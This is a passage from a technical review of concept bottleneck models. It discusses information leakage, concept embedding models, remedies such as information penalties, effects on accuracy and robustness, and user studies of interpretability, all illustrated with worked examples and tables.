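With automated concepts, replacing the bottleneck's scores with true values lowered accuracy at least as much as rounding them did. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the models relied on leaked information that any intervention destroys. But rounding also removes legitimate information about uncertainty, such as the difference between 0.55 and 0.95, and the inserted value may be badly chosen. The drop in accuracy is therefore an upper estimate of the harm from leakage alone.

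The same thing happened with photographs of 25 bird species. Correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a bottleneck trained on human annotations from 39.6 to 70.6 percent, but lowered the accuracy of one with concepts labelled by CLIP from 84.8 to 44.5 percent. Although this result also comes from a single run, the difference is large.

### Concept embedding models and random interventions

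A concept embedding model has extra room in each concept by design. With c⁺ as the vector for "present", c⁻ as the vector for "absent" and p as the concept's predicted probability, the downstream model receives

p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻.

The concept loss applies only to p, so the vectors, which have 16 numbers each in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, can hold any other information that helps with the task.

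An intervention sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the vectors without changing it. Suppose that for a small red object c⁺ is (1, −1) and c⁻ is (−1, −1), where the first number represents colour and the second size. If the encoder wrongly sets p to 0.1, the mixture is (−0.8, −1), which the downstream model treats as small and blue. Setting p to 1 gives (1, −1), which is small and red. Unlike the single score r, the vector keeps the size information when a person corrects the colour.

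The downstream model also has to learn to respond to such corrections, so during training the method randomly replaces each p with the concept's true value, typically with probability 0.25. Concept embedding models trained without these replacements usually improve only slightly when people correct their concepts.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* criticizes the design. Task accuracy correlated with the amount of task information in the vectors but not with concept accuracy. In an earlier experiment the paper cites, removing up to 90 percent of the bird concepts barely changed task accuracy. The paper also reports that stronger concept supervision increased the information each vector carried about other concepts, whereas it reduced leakage in ordinary bottlenecks.

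Random interventions during training can also cause what the paper calls alignment leakage. An intervention always selects the vector that matches the true concept, so an encoder that can recognise a small red object from the image could store "small red" in c⁺ and nothing useful in c⁻. When a person then sets the colour to red, the answer improves only because this selects the vector that already contains the class. The researchers found signs of this on the birds and on one synthetic data set, but not on dSprites, 3D Shapes or the skin lesions. A good response to interventions is therefore weaker evidence for these models than for an ordinary bottleneck.

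Extra information in the vectors may also be unusable on new kinds of input. Skirzyński and colleagues studied robots whose foot shapes never appeared in training. A simple classifier trained on these robots' embedding vectors could tell pointy feet from flat ones with at least 99 percent accuracy in each of four runs. A classifier trained on the familiar foot shapes was between 30 and 90 percent accurate on the new ones. The vectors contained the missing concept, but a classifier trained on the familiar shapes could not reliably detect it in the new robots.

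### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the downstream model receives it, which gives "hard" concepts. In the colour example, 0.7 and 0.9 both become 1, so the model can no longer tell small red objects from large ones and its accuracy falls to 75 percent. Rounding also discards any genuine uncertainty about colour.

Havasi and colleagues introduced an autoregressive version of hard concepts in 2022. It predicts concepts one at a time, using earlier concepts to help predict later ones. If most red objects are large, for instance, the predicted colour can help the model predict size. The model can therefore capture legitimate correlations between concepts without encoding them in intermediate scores. The method still cannot supply a concept that is missing from the list, and its designers must choose the order of prediction.

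Decision trees can help find leaks. Among the attempts to reduce leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga lists a tree-based method that Ragkousis and Parbhoo proposed in 2024. In the colour example, a tree that receives true colour can split the images only once, into blue and red. A tree that receives r splits them at about 0.4 and again at about 0.8, but the second split has no meaning because colour has only two values. Removing that split removes the leak but also brings accuracy back down to 75 percent.

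#### An information penalty

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that ordinary training requires each coordinate to contain its concept but never requires it to exclude anything else. They add a penalty on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that coordinate Zⱼ carries about the image X beyond its concept. Training maximizes

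log q(y | z) + β Σⱼ log q(cⱼ | zⱼ) − γ Σⱼ KL(p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ)).

The terms reward correct answers and correct concepts, while the penalty pulls each coordinate towards a target that depends only on its concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the targets are 3 and −3. The encoder adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the penalty for an encoder output f is half its squared distance from the target.

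Suppose the encoder gives small red objects an output of 2 and large red ones an output of 4. Each output incurs a penalty of γ/2, and given the noise, the downstream model can identify the size correctly 84 percent of the time. If a higher γ moves the outputs to 2.9 and 3.1, the penalty nearly disappears and the model can identify the size correctly only 54 percent of the time.

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld the labels of some properties. They then estimated the percentage of uncertainty about those properties that the representation removed beyond what the labelled concepts explain. Each cell of the table gives this percentage, followed by task accuracy.

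| Model | MPI3D | 3D Shapes | CIFAR-10 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| Concept embedding model | 43.2 / 100 | 15.8 / 100 | 27.2 / 73.1 | 3.9 / 77.5 |
| Autoregressive model | 28.2 / 24.2 | 18.4 / 29.7 | 18.2 / 68.9 | 3.9 / 75.5 |
| Weak information penalty | 10.7 / 92.7 | 2.5 / 100 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
| Strong information penalty | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

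A strong penalty removed the withheld information from the two collections of simple images (MPI3D and 3D Shapes), and task accuracy fell sharply. The penalty had much less effect on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs, where most of the withheld information remained. Concept accuracy on the bird images fell from 96.3 to 95.8 percent.

The autoregressive model's measured leakage is as high as the ordinary bottleneck's, but the comparison is misleading because the measurement covers the representation before rounding, and the downstream model receives only the rounded version. The autoregressive model's low accuracy on the simple images suggests that the extra information never reaches the answer.

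The measure can also understate leakage. On 3D Shapes, the task is to name the object's shape. The labelled concepts contain little information about shape, so the most restricted models scored only about 30 percent. With the weak penalty, the model still named every shape correctly, so its concept scores must have contained information about shape. The measured leakage was only 2.5 percent because the measure covered only the colours of the floor and wall.

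Almudévar and colleagues don't regard the lower accuracy as a defect, since it shows that predictions rely less on information outside the concepts. They also found that models responded best to interventions under weak and medium penalties, particularly when people corrected only some of the concepts.

### The argument for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga objects to treating every leak as a fault. The argument depends on five premises:

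1. Concept lists are normally incomplete.
2. With an incomplete list, a model without leakage loses accuracy.
3. That loss is unacceptable in practice.
4. Some leakage leaves the concepts correctable.
5. By the field's usual measures, a model with such leakage is as interpretable as one without it.

There is good evidence that concept lists are often incomplete, and the loss of accuracy follows from the limit on how much information a strict bottleneck can carry. Whether that loss is acceptable is a value judgment. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* instead concludes that if the concepts cannot predict the task and nobody can supply more, the task is unsuitable for a concept-based model with that data set.

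The same paper gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from features of a local biopsy, such as the grade of the tumour. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model encodes signs of spread in its score for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to grade, which is unsafe even if the extra information makes the model more accurate on average.

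#### When leakage leaves concepts correctable

Espinosa Zarlenga's answer is to keep the extra information separate from the part that an intervention changes. Suppose each concept's representation consists of a concept part C̄ᵢ, which interventions overwrite, and a residual part Rᵢ, which they leave alone. Let R stand for all the residual parts together. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

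- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), so the residuals supply everything about the task that the concepts lack.
- **Localization:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), so the concept part still contributes as much about the task as the true concept would. The subscript −i means all concepts except i.

The single score r fails because its information about size is stored in the same number that an intervention overwrites. A model with colour in one coordinate and size in another passes, because the size coordinate adds the missing half bit and colour still contributes 1 bit once size is known. If the second coordinate contained the class itself, the model would meet the sufficiency condition but fail localization, because colour would add nothing.

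Benign leakage can still include accidental cues. A coordinate for the sand or grass background described earlier would meet both conditions if the background always revealed the size of red objects. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a serious concern but considers them a general problem of neural networks.

To encourage benign leakage, the paper adds a loss that measures task errors after every concept has its true value:

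L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x) with C set to c), y).

A theorem shows that minimizing this loss maximizes I(Y; R | C) if interventions leave the residual intact and the downstream model is flexible enough. This guarantees sufficiency but not localization. In the example, a residual that carries size and one that carries the class both bring L_int to 0, so the loss does not favour the first, which keeps colour in use.

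Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that training will usually find the model that keeps colour in use, which is simpler because its encoder would not have to store the concept a second time elsewhere. The support for this hypothesis is experimental. In one test, an ordinary network was trained with L_int and no concept loss, while true concept values overwrote 22 of its units. The network learned to respond to corrections, and its own values in those units predicted the matching concepts with an average AUC of 80.8 percent, well above chance but below the 94 percent or so that models trained on concept labels normally achieve on this data.

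Across several data sets, L_int also made models with side channels and concept embedding models respond well to interventions. It was less successful where an intervention overwrites the leaked information. On the animal data with only nine concepts, a joint bottleneck with a single score per concept started more accurate than an independent one but became less accurate as the researchers corrected its concepts, much as in the colour example.

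### Whether similar weights mean similar reasoning

The main evidence that leakage does not harm interpretability comes from the bird photographs with 22 labelled concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compared an independent bottleneck with a model that had the same concepts plus 500 free activations, using a linear downstream model for both, and counted how many of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species the two models shared.

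| Model | Task accuracy | Concept AUC | Shared top-five inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 47.6% | 93.9% | 4.45, with a second training run |
| 500 free activations, with L_int | 73.3% | 93.7% | 4.31 |
| 500 free activations, without L_int | – | – | 2.01 |

The model with L_int also responded better to interventions than the independent bottleneck. Nearly all of its largest weights were on concepts, although it had 500 other inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that this model uses concepts much as the independent bottleneck does, and asks why people should call only one of them interpretable.

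The colour example shows why this conclusion does not follow. Let r be 1 for red and 0 for blue, and let an unlabelled coordinate u be 1 for large and −1 for small. A linear model can compute:

- blue: 5
- small red: 10r − u
- large red: 10r + u

Colour has by far the largest weight for both red classes, as it would in a model that used colour alone. But the colour terms are equal for small and large red objects, so the model can separate them only by u. All of the improvement from 75 to 100 percent therefore comes from u, even though its weight is small.

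If two bird species have the same 22 concept values, the model can only tell them apart using the free activations. Five hundred small weights can also add up to more than five large ones. A weight's size also depends on the scale of its input, since multiplying an activation by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 leaves the model's answers unchanged. Unlike the free activations, concept scores are limited to values between 0 and 1.

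Mistakes in predicting the listed concepts seem to cause much of a strict bottleneck's lost accuracy on these birds. The extra accuracy therefore probably doesn't come only from information about missing concepts, as the free activations may also carry better evidence about the listed ones. In that case, a reader would see an incorrect wing colour and a correct species without learning what led the model to its answer.

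Swapping the free activations between images while keeping the concepts fixed would test this more directly, as Zabounidis and colleagues did for their side channels. If most answers stayed the same, the concepts would explain most of the model's behaviour. Similar weights and good responses to corrections show that concepts influence the answer, but they don't show how often something else determines it.

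Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. The first claim is plausible, especially for someone who mainly wants to correct mistakes. The second is mistaken, because an incomplete list can fully explain the model's answer even when it cannot explain the right one. A model that receives only a yes-or-no colour might answer "large red" for every red object. It would be wrong about every small one, but a reader who knew the colour and the rule could predict all its answers. With the free coordinate u, the model is right every time, but the same reader can no longer tell which of the two red classes it will choose.

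## Effects on downstream accuracy

Concept labels can raise or lower a network's accuracy. They tend to help when the task has few labelled examples, when image backgrounds change after training, or when people defined the task in terms of the labelled concepts. When there are many training images and the test images resemble them, an unconstrained network usually does at least as well as an ordinary bottleneck. It does much better when the list of concepts is incomplete. On the birds labelled with 22 attributes, for example, the strict bottleneck was 17 points less accurate than the unconstrained network.

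### What concept scores can add

The effect on the best achievable accuracy depends on how the downstream model receives the concepts. In a bottleneck, the concept scores g(x) replace the image x as the downstream model's input, so the best achievable accuracy cannot rise.

A designer can instead append the scores, so that the downstream model receives both x and g(x). This may look like extra information, but it leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged:

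1. Take any rule h that uses both inputs and predicts h(x, g(x)).
2. Define a second rule, h′(x) = h(x, g(x)), which computes the scores for itself. It needs only the image and always gives the same prediction as h.
3. Any accuracy that is possible with the appended scores is therefore possible without them.
4. The reverse is also true, because a rule that receives both inputs can ignore the scores.

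In terms of information,

I(Y; X, g(X)) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; g(X) | X),

and the last term is 0 because anyone who has the image can work out the scores.

The proof concerns the best possible rule, which a particular downstream model may be unable to compute. Suppose the task is to predict m, which is 1 for small blue and large red objects and 0 for the others. A linear model that receives colour and size can classify at most three of the four kinds of object correctly, or 75 percent. If another network computes m from the image and appends it, the linear model reaches 100 percent. Appended scores also help a downstream model whose representation lacks information. If the representation encodes only colour, a size score computed from the image restores the lost half bit. In both cases, an unrestricted model could have done equally well from the image alone. Only concept values from a source other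 than the image, such as a person looking at the bird itself, can raise the best achievable accuracy.

When concept labels serve only as an extra training loss, the form of the downstream model's input doesn't change. The loss affects only which solution training finds, so a large enough network could reach the same best accuracy with or without it.

### Where gains can come from

Real networks learn from a limited number of examples, and training may not find the best solution. Concept labels can help with both problems, and they also add the annotators' knowledge of which properties matter.

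Koh and colleagues worked out a simple case. The input is a list of d normally distributed numbers, the k concepts are noisy linear functions of the input, and the label is a noisy linear function of the concepts. An independent bottleneck and an ordinary linear regression both approach the best achievable error as the training set grows. Koh and colleagues compared how far each remains above it in large samples. The bottleneck's excess error, divided by the regression's, is at most

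((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_Y² is the variance of the noise in the label and σ_C² that of the noise in the concepts. With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the ratio is 0.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. If σ_C² rises to 10, the ratio is 0.91 and the advantage nearly disappears. The ordinary regression has to estimate 1,000 weights from the noisy label. The bottleneck estimates only 10 weights from it and learns the others from the concept labels, which helps if those are cleaner. The calculation also assumes that the concepts are complete.

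*CoT Information* (2025) proves a related result about labelled intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought (CoT). If a wrong rule gives the wrong final answer for 1 percent of inputs, the chance that 50 random examples fail to expose it is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61 percent. If the rule also gets an intermediate step wrong for 20 percent of inputs, and the learner checks the steps as well, the chance falls to 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. In the usual theory, the number of examples needed for an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε. With labelled steps it is proportional to 1/I(ε), where I(ε) measures how informative the steps are, so the learner needs fewer examples when I(ε) is larger than ε. The proof covers a finite set of candidate rules, one of which gets every step and answer right, a condition that concept labels rarely meet.

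Using concepts as an extra loss has less theoretical support. Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, found that a bottleneck drastically changed how well three-layer linear networks generalize, but training them to predict the concepts as additional outputs did not. Deep non-linear networks may behave differently. *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* (2018), which applies concept labels to a deep network's hidden layers, presents them as a way to improve generalization when training data are scarce or come from a different domain.

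### Disentanglement and sample efficiency

Researchers have long argued that disentangled representations should make downstream models more sample-efficient, meaning that they need fewer labelled examples to learn a task. The two main tests, both published in 2019, led to different conclusions.

Locatello and colleagues trained downstream models to recover the true factors from the representations learned by the encoders in their study of unsupervised disentanglement. The models were either logistic regressions or gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The researchers measured efficiency by dividing the average accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the average accuracy with 10,000. They found that more disentangled representations did not reliably have higher ratios.

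Disentanglement correlated with downstream accuracy on the variants of dSprites, and to some degree on 3D Shapes, but not on the other data sets. Locatello and colleagues were unsure how to interpret this correlation, because some disentanglement scores may also rise just because a representation contains more information about the factors. They also warned that their methods rarely produced well-disentangled representations, so encoders trained with labels might give a different result.

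van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, used a harder task modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the model chooses the missing picture from six candidates. One, two or three factors, such as wall colour, stay constant along each row. The model has to work out which factors these are from the two complete rows, then find the candidate that continues the pattern in the third.

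"Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?" reports results from 360 encoders trained without labels, half on modified dSprites images and half on 3D Shapes. Ten reasoning networks were trained on the fixed representation from each encoder, for a total of 3,600. Early in training, the networks were more accurate when they used more disentangled representations. The best predictors of accuracy were two disentanglement scores that test how coordinates behave when one factor stays fixed and the others vary. DCI was a slightly worse predictor, and MIG was a weak one.

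After 100,000 training steps, disentanglement no longer correlated strongly with accuracy, which was better predicted by how accurately the encoder's own decoder could reconstruct the pictures. With enough examples, the reasoning networks could apparently solve the puzzles even when the factors were mixed, provided the representation contained the necessary information. The advantage of disentanglement with "few" examples was clearest during the first 20,000 steps, but at 32 new puzzles per step, that was still 640,000 puzzles.

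#### Why the two studies differ

Van Steenkiste and colleagues emphasize that the earlier task was much simpler. Recovering a factor means reading one value from one picture, whereas the puzzles require comparing pictures. If colour and size share coordinates, a change in size can hide that the colour has stayed the same.

The studies also used different measures. Locatello and colleagues divided accuracy with 100 examples by accuracy with 10,000, while van Steenkiste and colleagues compared accuracies directly. The ratio does not capture an advantage that is present at both sample sizes. For example, a representation with accuracies of 60 and 80 percent has a ratio of 0.75, and so does one with 45 and 60 percent. Van Steenkiste and colleagues also built their puzzles from the two image collections on which the earlier study had found some correlation between disentanglement and accuracy,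 so their result may not extend to the other collections.

In their later work on pairs of images, Locatello and colleagues repeated the puzzle experiment on 3D Shapes. Encoders with a lower training loss again led to better reasoning, but only when the reasoning networks had been trained on few examples.

#### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies also report that models need fewer labels, but most compare methods that differ in more than disentanglement. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026), classifiers trained on 100 examples from 3D Shapes kept 89.0 percent of the accuracy they reached with 10,000, compared with 86.3 percent for a rival method. The rival methods were also designed to disentangle, and the measure is again a ratio, so the result is weak evidence that disentanglement itself reduces the number of labels needed.

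*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) compares networks that represent arrangements of atoms. It tests how well linear models can recover geometric information from each network's representation, measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. PaiNN's representation gave an R² of 0.30 with 50 labelled examples, while SchNet's gave 0.26 with 2,000. PaiNN's needed far fewer labelled examples, but the networks also differ in architecture and training task, so how they organize information may not fully explain the difference.

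In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, *Disentangled World Models* (2025) uses a beta-VAE to transfer knowledge from videos to a new task. Its method scored 817 on a simulated running task, while the other three methods scored between 510 and 662. Part of the lead may come from the videos themselves. Performance fell when the beta-VAE had too few coordinates to separate the factors.

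*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect because it keeps the trained network fixed. It starts with an image classifier whose last layer describes each class by a few features, usually no more than five, and gives every feature a weight of 0 or 1. Some features respond to unrelated things, such as certain birds and certain cars. The method groups images by which internal units are active when a feature responds, then splits the feature into one concept per group. Each class then uses only the concepts that apply to it.

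To measure the benefit, the researchers had the model list enough classes to include the right one at a chosen rate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, lists that included the right class 88 percent of the time were 34 percent shorter after the split. The simple last layer cannot separate mixed features, so disentangled inputs help it more than they would help a flexible downstream model. The method finds its concepts without human labels, and people still have to interpret them.

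### Labelled concepts against unconstrained networks

Human-labelled concepts improved accuracy most clearly on the knee X-rays. The joint and sequential bottlenecks of Koh and colleagues had a typical error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for the same network trained without concepts. The network that used the concepts only as an extra loss had an error of 0.425, so about 70 percent of the improvement came without a bottleneck. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the labels. The task also suits concept labels unusually well, because the concepts are findings that radiologists use directly when they assess the grade.

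The sequential bottleneck, trained on about a quarter of the data, was roughly as accurate as the ordinary network trained on all of it. This reduces the number of X-rays needed but not the number of labels. A quarter of the training set is about 5,300 images, which need nearly 59,000 labels if each has ten findings and a grade, while the ordinary network used about 21,000 grades. Koh and colleagues suggest that this trade-off is worthwhile in medicine, where another image may require an invasive procedure but a doctor already examining an image can add findings with little extra effort.

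On the bird images, the joint bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network with few training images, but less accurate with many. The independent and sequential bottlenecks were less accurate than the ordinary network throughout. The ordinary network had an error of 17.5 percent with a layer as narrow as the concept layer and 17.3 percent without one, so the narrowness of the concept layer did not cause the lower accuracy.

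#### How many concept labels a model needs

In *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) compared concept bottlenecks with encoders trained on pairs of images, using dSprites and 3D Shapes. Both needed labels for almost 40 percent of the training images before their average concept accuracy exceeded 60 percent, although the bottlenecks generally made better use of their labels. The pair-trained encoders also learned some concepts poorly when others caused larger visual changes. For example, they had more trouble learning the other concepts when shapes moved long distances across the image.

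Kazhdan and colleagues also tested a method that extracts concepts from a network already trained on the task. With 500 labelled images, it achieved high task accuracy on all three of their dSprites tasks, but its concept accuracy depended on the task. It recovered shape well when the task was to name the shape. It did worse when the task was to say whether the shape was a heart or large, but not both, because a network can solve that task without keeping the exact shape and size. These results show that a model may need few concept labels to predict the task but many more to predict the concepts.

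#### A bottleneck that beats the unconstrained network

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, designed a bottleneck called coop-CBM to close the remaining gap in accuracy. During training, the encoder predicts the task label directly as well as the concepts, which encourages it to learn features useful for both. The final prediction still uses only the concepts. An optional second loss, the concept orthogonal loss, makes the encoder's internal features similar for images that share a concept value and perpendicular for images that don't.

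The table gives task accuracy in percent. The first two rows come from Koh and colleagues. The others come from Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, whose coop-CBM figures include the orthogonal loss. TIL is a set of images for classifying cancer cells.

| Data set | Concepts | Joint bottleneck | Coop-CBM | Unconstrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 112 bird attributes | 80.1 | – | 82.5 |
| CUB, backgrounds reassigned | Bird attributes | 51.8 | – | 37.3 |
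| CUB | Bird attributes | 80.1 | 84.1 | 82.3 |
| AwA2 | 85 animal attributes | 95.4 | 97.0 | 96.2 |
| TIL | Cancer-image concepts | 49.6 | 54.2 | 51.1 |
| CUB, coloured backgrounds as in training | Bird attributes | 83.6 | 85.8 | 86.9 |
| CUB, coloured backgrounds changed | Bird attributes | 32.9 | 36.2 | 27.7 |
| CelebA, hair colour as in training | Face attributes | 94.7 | 95.9 | 96.5 |
| CelebA, hair colour changed | Face attributes | 80.1 | 82.0 | 76.3 |

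On the three ordinary tests, coop-CBM was 0.8 to 3.1 points more accurate than the unconstrained network, while the joint bottleneck was less accurate than both. But the unconstrained network was trained without concept labels. When Koh and colleagues trained a network to predict the bird attributes as an extra loss, it reached 83.8 percent, close to coop-CBM's 84.1. The labels alone could therefore account for most of coop-CBM's lead on the bird test.

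To check whether leakage explained the result, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou also rounded the concept scores to 0 or 1 during training. Accuracy on the birds fell from 84.1 to 83.2 percent with the orthogonal loss, and from 83.6 to 82.1 percent without it. Both versions kept most of their accuracy, but the one without the orthogonal loss no longer beat the unconstrained network.

#### Comparisons from 2026

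Bottlenecks beat trained unconstrained networks on the X-rays and the three ordinary coop-CBM tests. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) nevertheless describes the unconstrained network's class accuracy as the highest a bottleneck can reach. That would be true of the best possible predictor, but a trained network may fall short of it. The paper adds penalties meant to reduce leakage. On CUB, these made bottlenecks more accurate at naming species and kept concept accuracy at least comparable. The gain on AwA2 was modest.

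*AnyBottle* (2026) reports bottlenecks that match or exceed the accuracy of an unconstrained "teacher" network on six image collections, using far fewer concepts than earlier methods. It adds concepts in rounds, without hand labeling, and concentrates on images where the bottleneck's predictions still differ from the teacher's. This makes high accuracy easier to reach than with a list fixed in advance, because the method can keep adding the concepts needed to match the teacher's predictions.

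When the list of concepts is fixed, the loss in accuracy depends partly on how the missing concepts relate to the labelled ones. If most red objects are large, for example, colour can partly substitute for a missing size label. Parisini and colleagues study bottlenecks and unconstrained classifiers that receive the same activations from a large pretrained network. For data with a linear and Gaussian structure, they derive a formula for the best accuracy a concept-based classifier can achieve. The formula separates the contributions of the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the relations between the two. There is less evidence for large language models, since Steerling-8B's benchmark scores do not isolate the effect of its concept module.

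### Changed backgrounds and damaged images

Koh and colleagues tested whether concepts make a model less dependent on accidental cues by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. During training, each species appeared against its own type of background, such as a forest path. For the test, they reassigned the backgrounds, so the same species might appear in a coffee shop. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 percent of the test images, while the concept bottleneck models misclassified 48.2 to 49.6 percent.

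Koh and colleagues explain that many species share each concept, so a concept like "black wing" appears against many backgrounds and correlates less with any one of them. This makes the shortcut harder to learn but does not remove it. If every species has one kind of background and one set of cleaned attributes, the background still determines every attribute in the training images, and an encoder could learn which group of backgrounds goes with black wings. The bottlenecks' concept errors were roughly 7 percent, about twice as high as on the original photographs, and their species errors at least doubled.

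Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou assigned each species a background colour that appeared behind it in 80 percent of the training images but only 30 percent of the changed test images. A model that relied on colour alone would score about 30 percent on the changed images. The unconstrained network scored 27.7 percent and coop-CBM scored 36.2 percent, so even the better model still depended heavily on the background.

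In the CelebA test, models classified faces as male or female after training on images in which blonde hair was correlated with being female. When that correlation changed, the joint bottleneck scored 80.1 percent and the unconstrained network 76.3 percent. The independent bottleneck scored 76.2 percent, about the same as the unconstrained network. Koh and colleagues had warned that an arbitrary set of concepts should not be expected to make a model more robust.

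Concepts helped less when images were damaged. Across seven kinds of damage to the bird photographs, including blur, snow and fog, average accuracy was 63.3 percent for the unconstrained network, 63.4 for the joint bottleneck and 64.9 for coop-CBM. Fog can obscure the features that both kinds of network use, including the wing patterns that a concept-trained encoder has to detect.

Faults in the concept labels can also create a shortcut. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou added random noise to the bird attributes, using the same noise level for all the species in each group of 20, so the noise level was a clue to the group. The joint bottleneck's accuracy fell from 80.1 to 71.0 percent, and coop-CBM's fell from 84.1 to 72.7 percent. An unconstrained network doesn't use concept labels, so the noise would not have changed its accuracy of 82.3 percent.

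## Whether people understand the downstream model better

Researchers call a model interpretable when people can do at least one of four things with it. Suppose a person looks at a picture of a large red object. A concept bottleneck has estimated r = 1 (red) and s = 0 (small) and output "small red".

- **Predicting the output:** from r = 1 and s = 0 alone, the person can tell that the model will answer "small red".
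- **Spotting errors:** the person notices that the answer, or the value of s, does not fit the picture.
- **Correcting the model:** the person sets s to 1, and the answer becomes "large red".
- **Deciding better:** the person's own final answer is right more often than it would be without the model.

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* that the most common test of understanding is simulability, the ability to predict what a model will do in new circumstances. But anyone who knows the scoring rules can predict every answer without seeing the picture, and will not catch any mistakes that way. Someone who copies an accurate model will also make better decisions without understanding it. The paper makes a similar point when it says that performance on tasks such as working with an AI system has no explicit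 correspondence to understanding.

### What the usual measures capture

User studies are rare in this field, so most papers rely on measures that need no participants. These include concept accuracy, sparsity (how few concepts the model marks as present in each input), and intervention curves, which plot task accuracy against the number of concepts that researchers set to their true values.

| Measure | Ability it bears on | What it leaves out |
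|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | Correcting: how many values need it | Whether a person notices a wrong value |
| Sparsity | Predicting: how many values a person has to read | Whether the values are right, and whether a person can combine them |
| Intervention curve | Correcting: how the model responds to true values | Whether people pick the right concepts and enter the right values |

None of them measures whether anyone decides better.

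A model can also score well on concept accuracy and sparsity without identifying concepts reliably. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, show two bird photographs with 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes in the CUB collection. A model that marked every attribute as absent would be right on roughly 90 percent of them. The model that Panousis and Marcos rate highest scored 90.2 percent, yet only 54 percent of the attributes it marked as present were in the annotations. Another of their models gave short explanations, marking only about six attributes per bird, but on average only about one of the six was correct.

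### Learning what the coordinates do

Disentanglement scores such as DCI are computed without human participants. Ross and colleagues designed a task to test whether people understand disentangled coordinates more easily. The task requires a model with a decoder.

1. The computer draws two random representations and decodes each into a picture.
2. The person sees both pictures, with a control such as a slider for every coordinate of one of them.
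3. Moving a slider redraws that picture at once, and the screen shows how far it still is from the other one.
4. The question ends when the distance falls below a set threshold. Anyone who has tried for long enough may give up and move on.

Suppose colour (r) and size (s) both vary continuously and the person needs to change only the colour. With a separate slider for each, the person only has to move the colour slider. If the sliders control r + s and r − s, moving either one by 1 changes both colour and size by half a unit, and the person has to find out that the two sliders must move together.

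Ross and colleagues ran large experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and smaller studies in which participants thought aloud. They used three datasets: dSprites, a collection of curves that each combine a straight line with a sine wave, and images of handwritten digits. For comparison, they asked people to guess the value of one hidden coordinate with the help of example pictures. On the two artificial datasets, the slider task distinguished disentangled models from mixed ones much more reliably than the guessing task did. On the digits, whose true factors are unknown, methods known to improve disentanglement on artificial data also produced representations that people found easier to use. Ross and colleagues knew of no earlier study with such evidence.

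This is evidence that separating coordinates helps people understand them, but the coordinates had no concept labels and no downstream model used them. Participants learned what each slider did by watching the picture change. Most concept bottlenecks have no decoder, so their users must rely on each coordinate's name and have no picture to check it against.

### How many concepts a person can use

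Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied explanations that relate a trained model's outputs to labelled concepts. Existing methods used hundreds or thousands of concepts, but they found in human studies that explanations with more than 32 concepts were much less useful in practice. They also found that the concepts were often harder for a model to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain.

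Thirty-two concepts is an upper bound, and a list of 20 may still be too long for some tasks. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a preference for seeing 32 concepts or fewer, which is a weaker claim than that people understand a model with 32. Many models exceed this limit. The bird bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues has 112 concepts, and Steerling-8B can use up to 160 for a single token, including unlabelled ones.

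Hiding the less important concepts shortens the list but can mislead users. Suppose the ten largest contributions add 3 points to the score for "crow", while the other 102 concepts each subtract 0.04. The total is 3 − 4.08 = −1.08. Users who see only the top ten would think that the concepts raise the score for "crow", when together they lower it.

### Believable concepts and right answers

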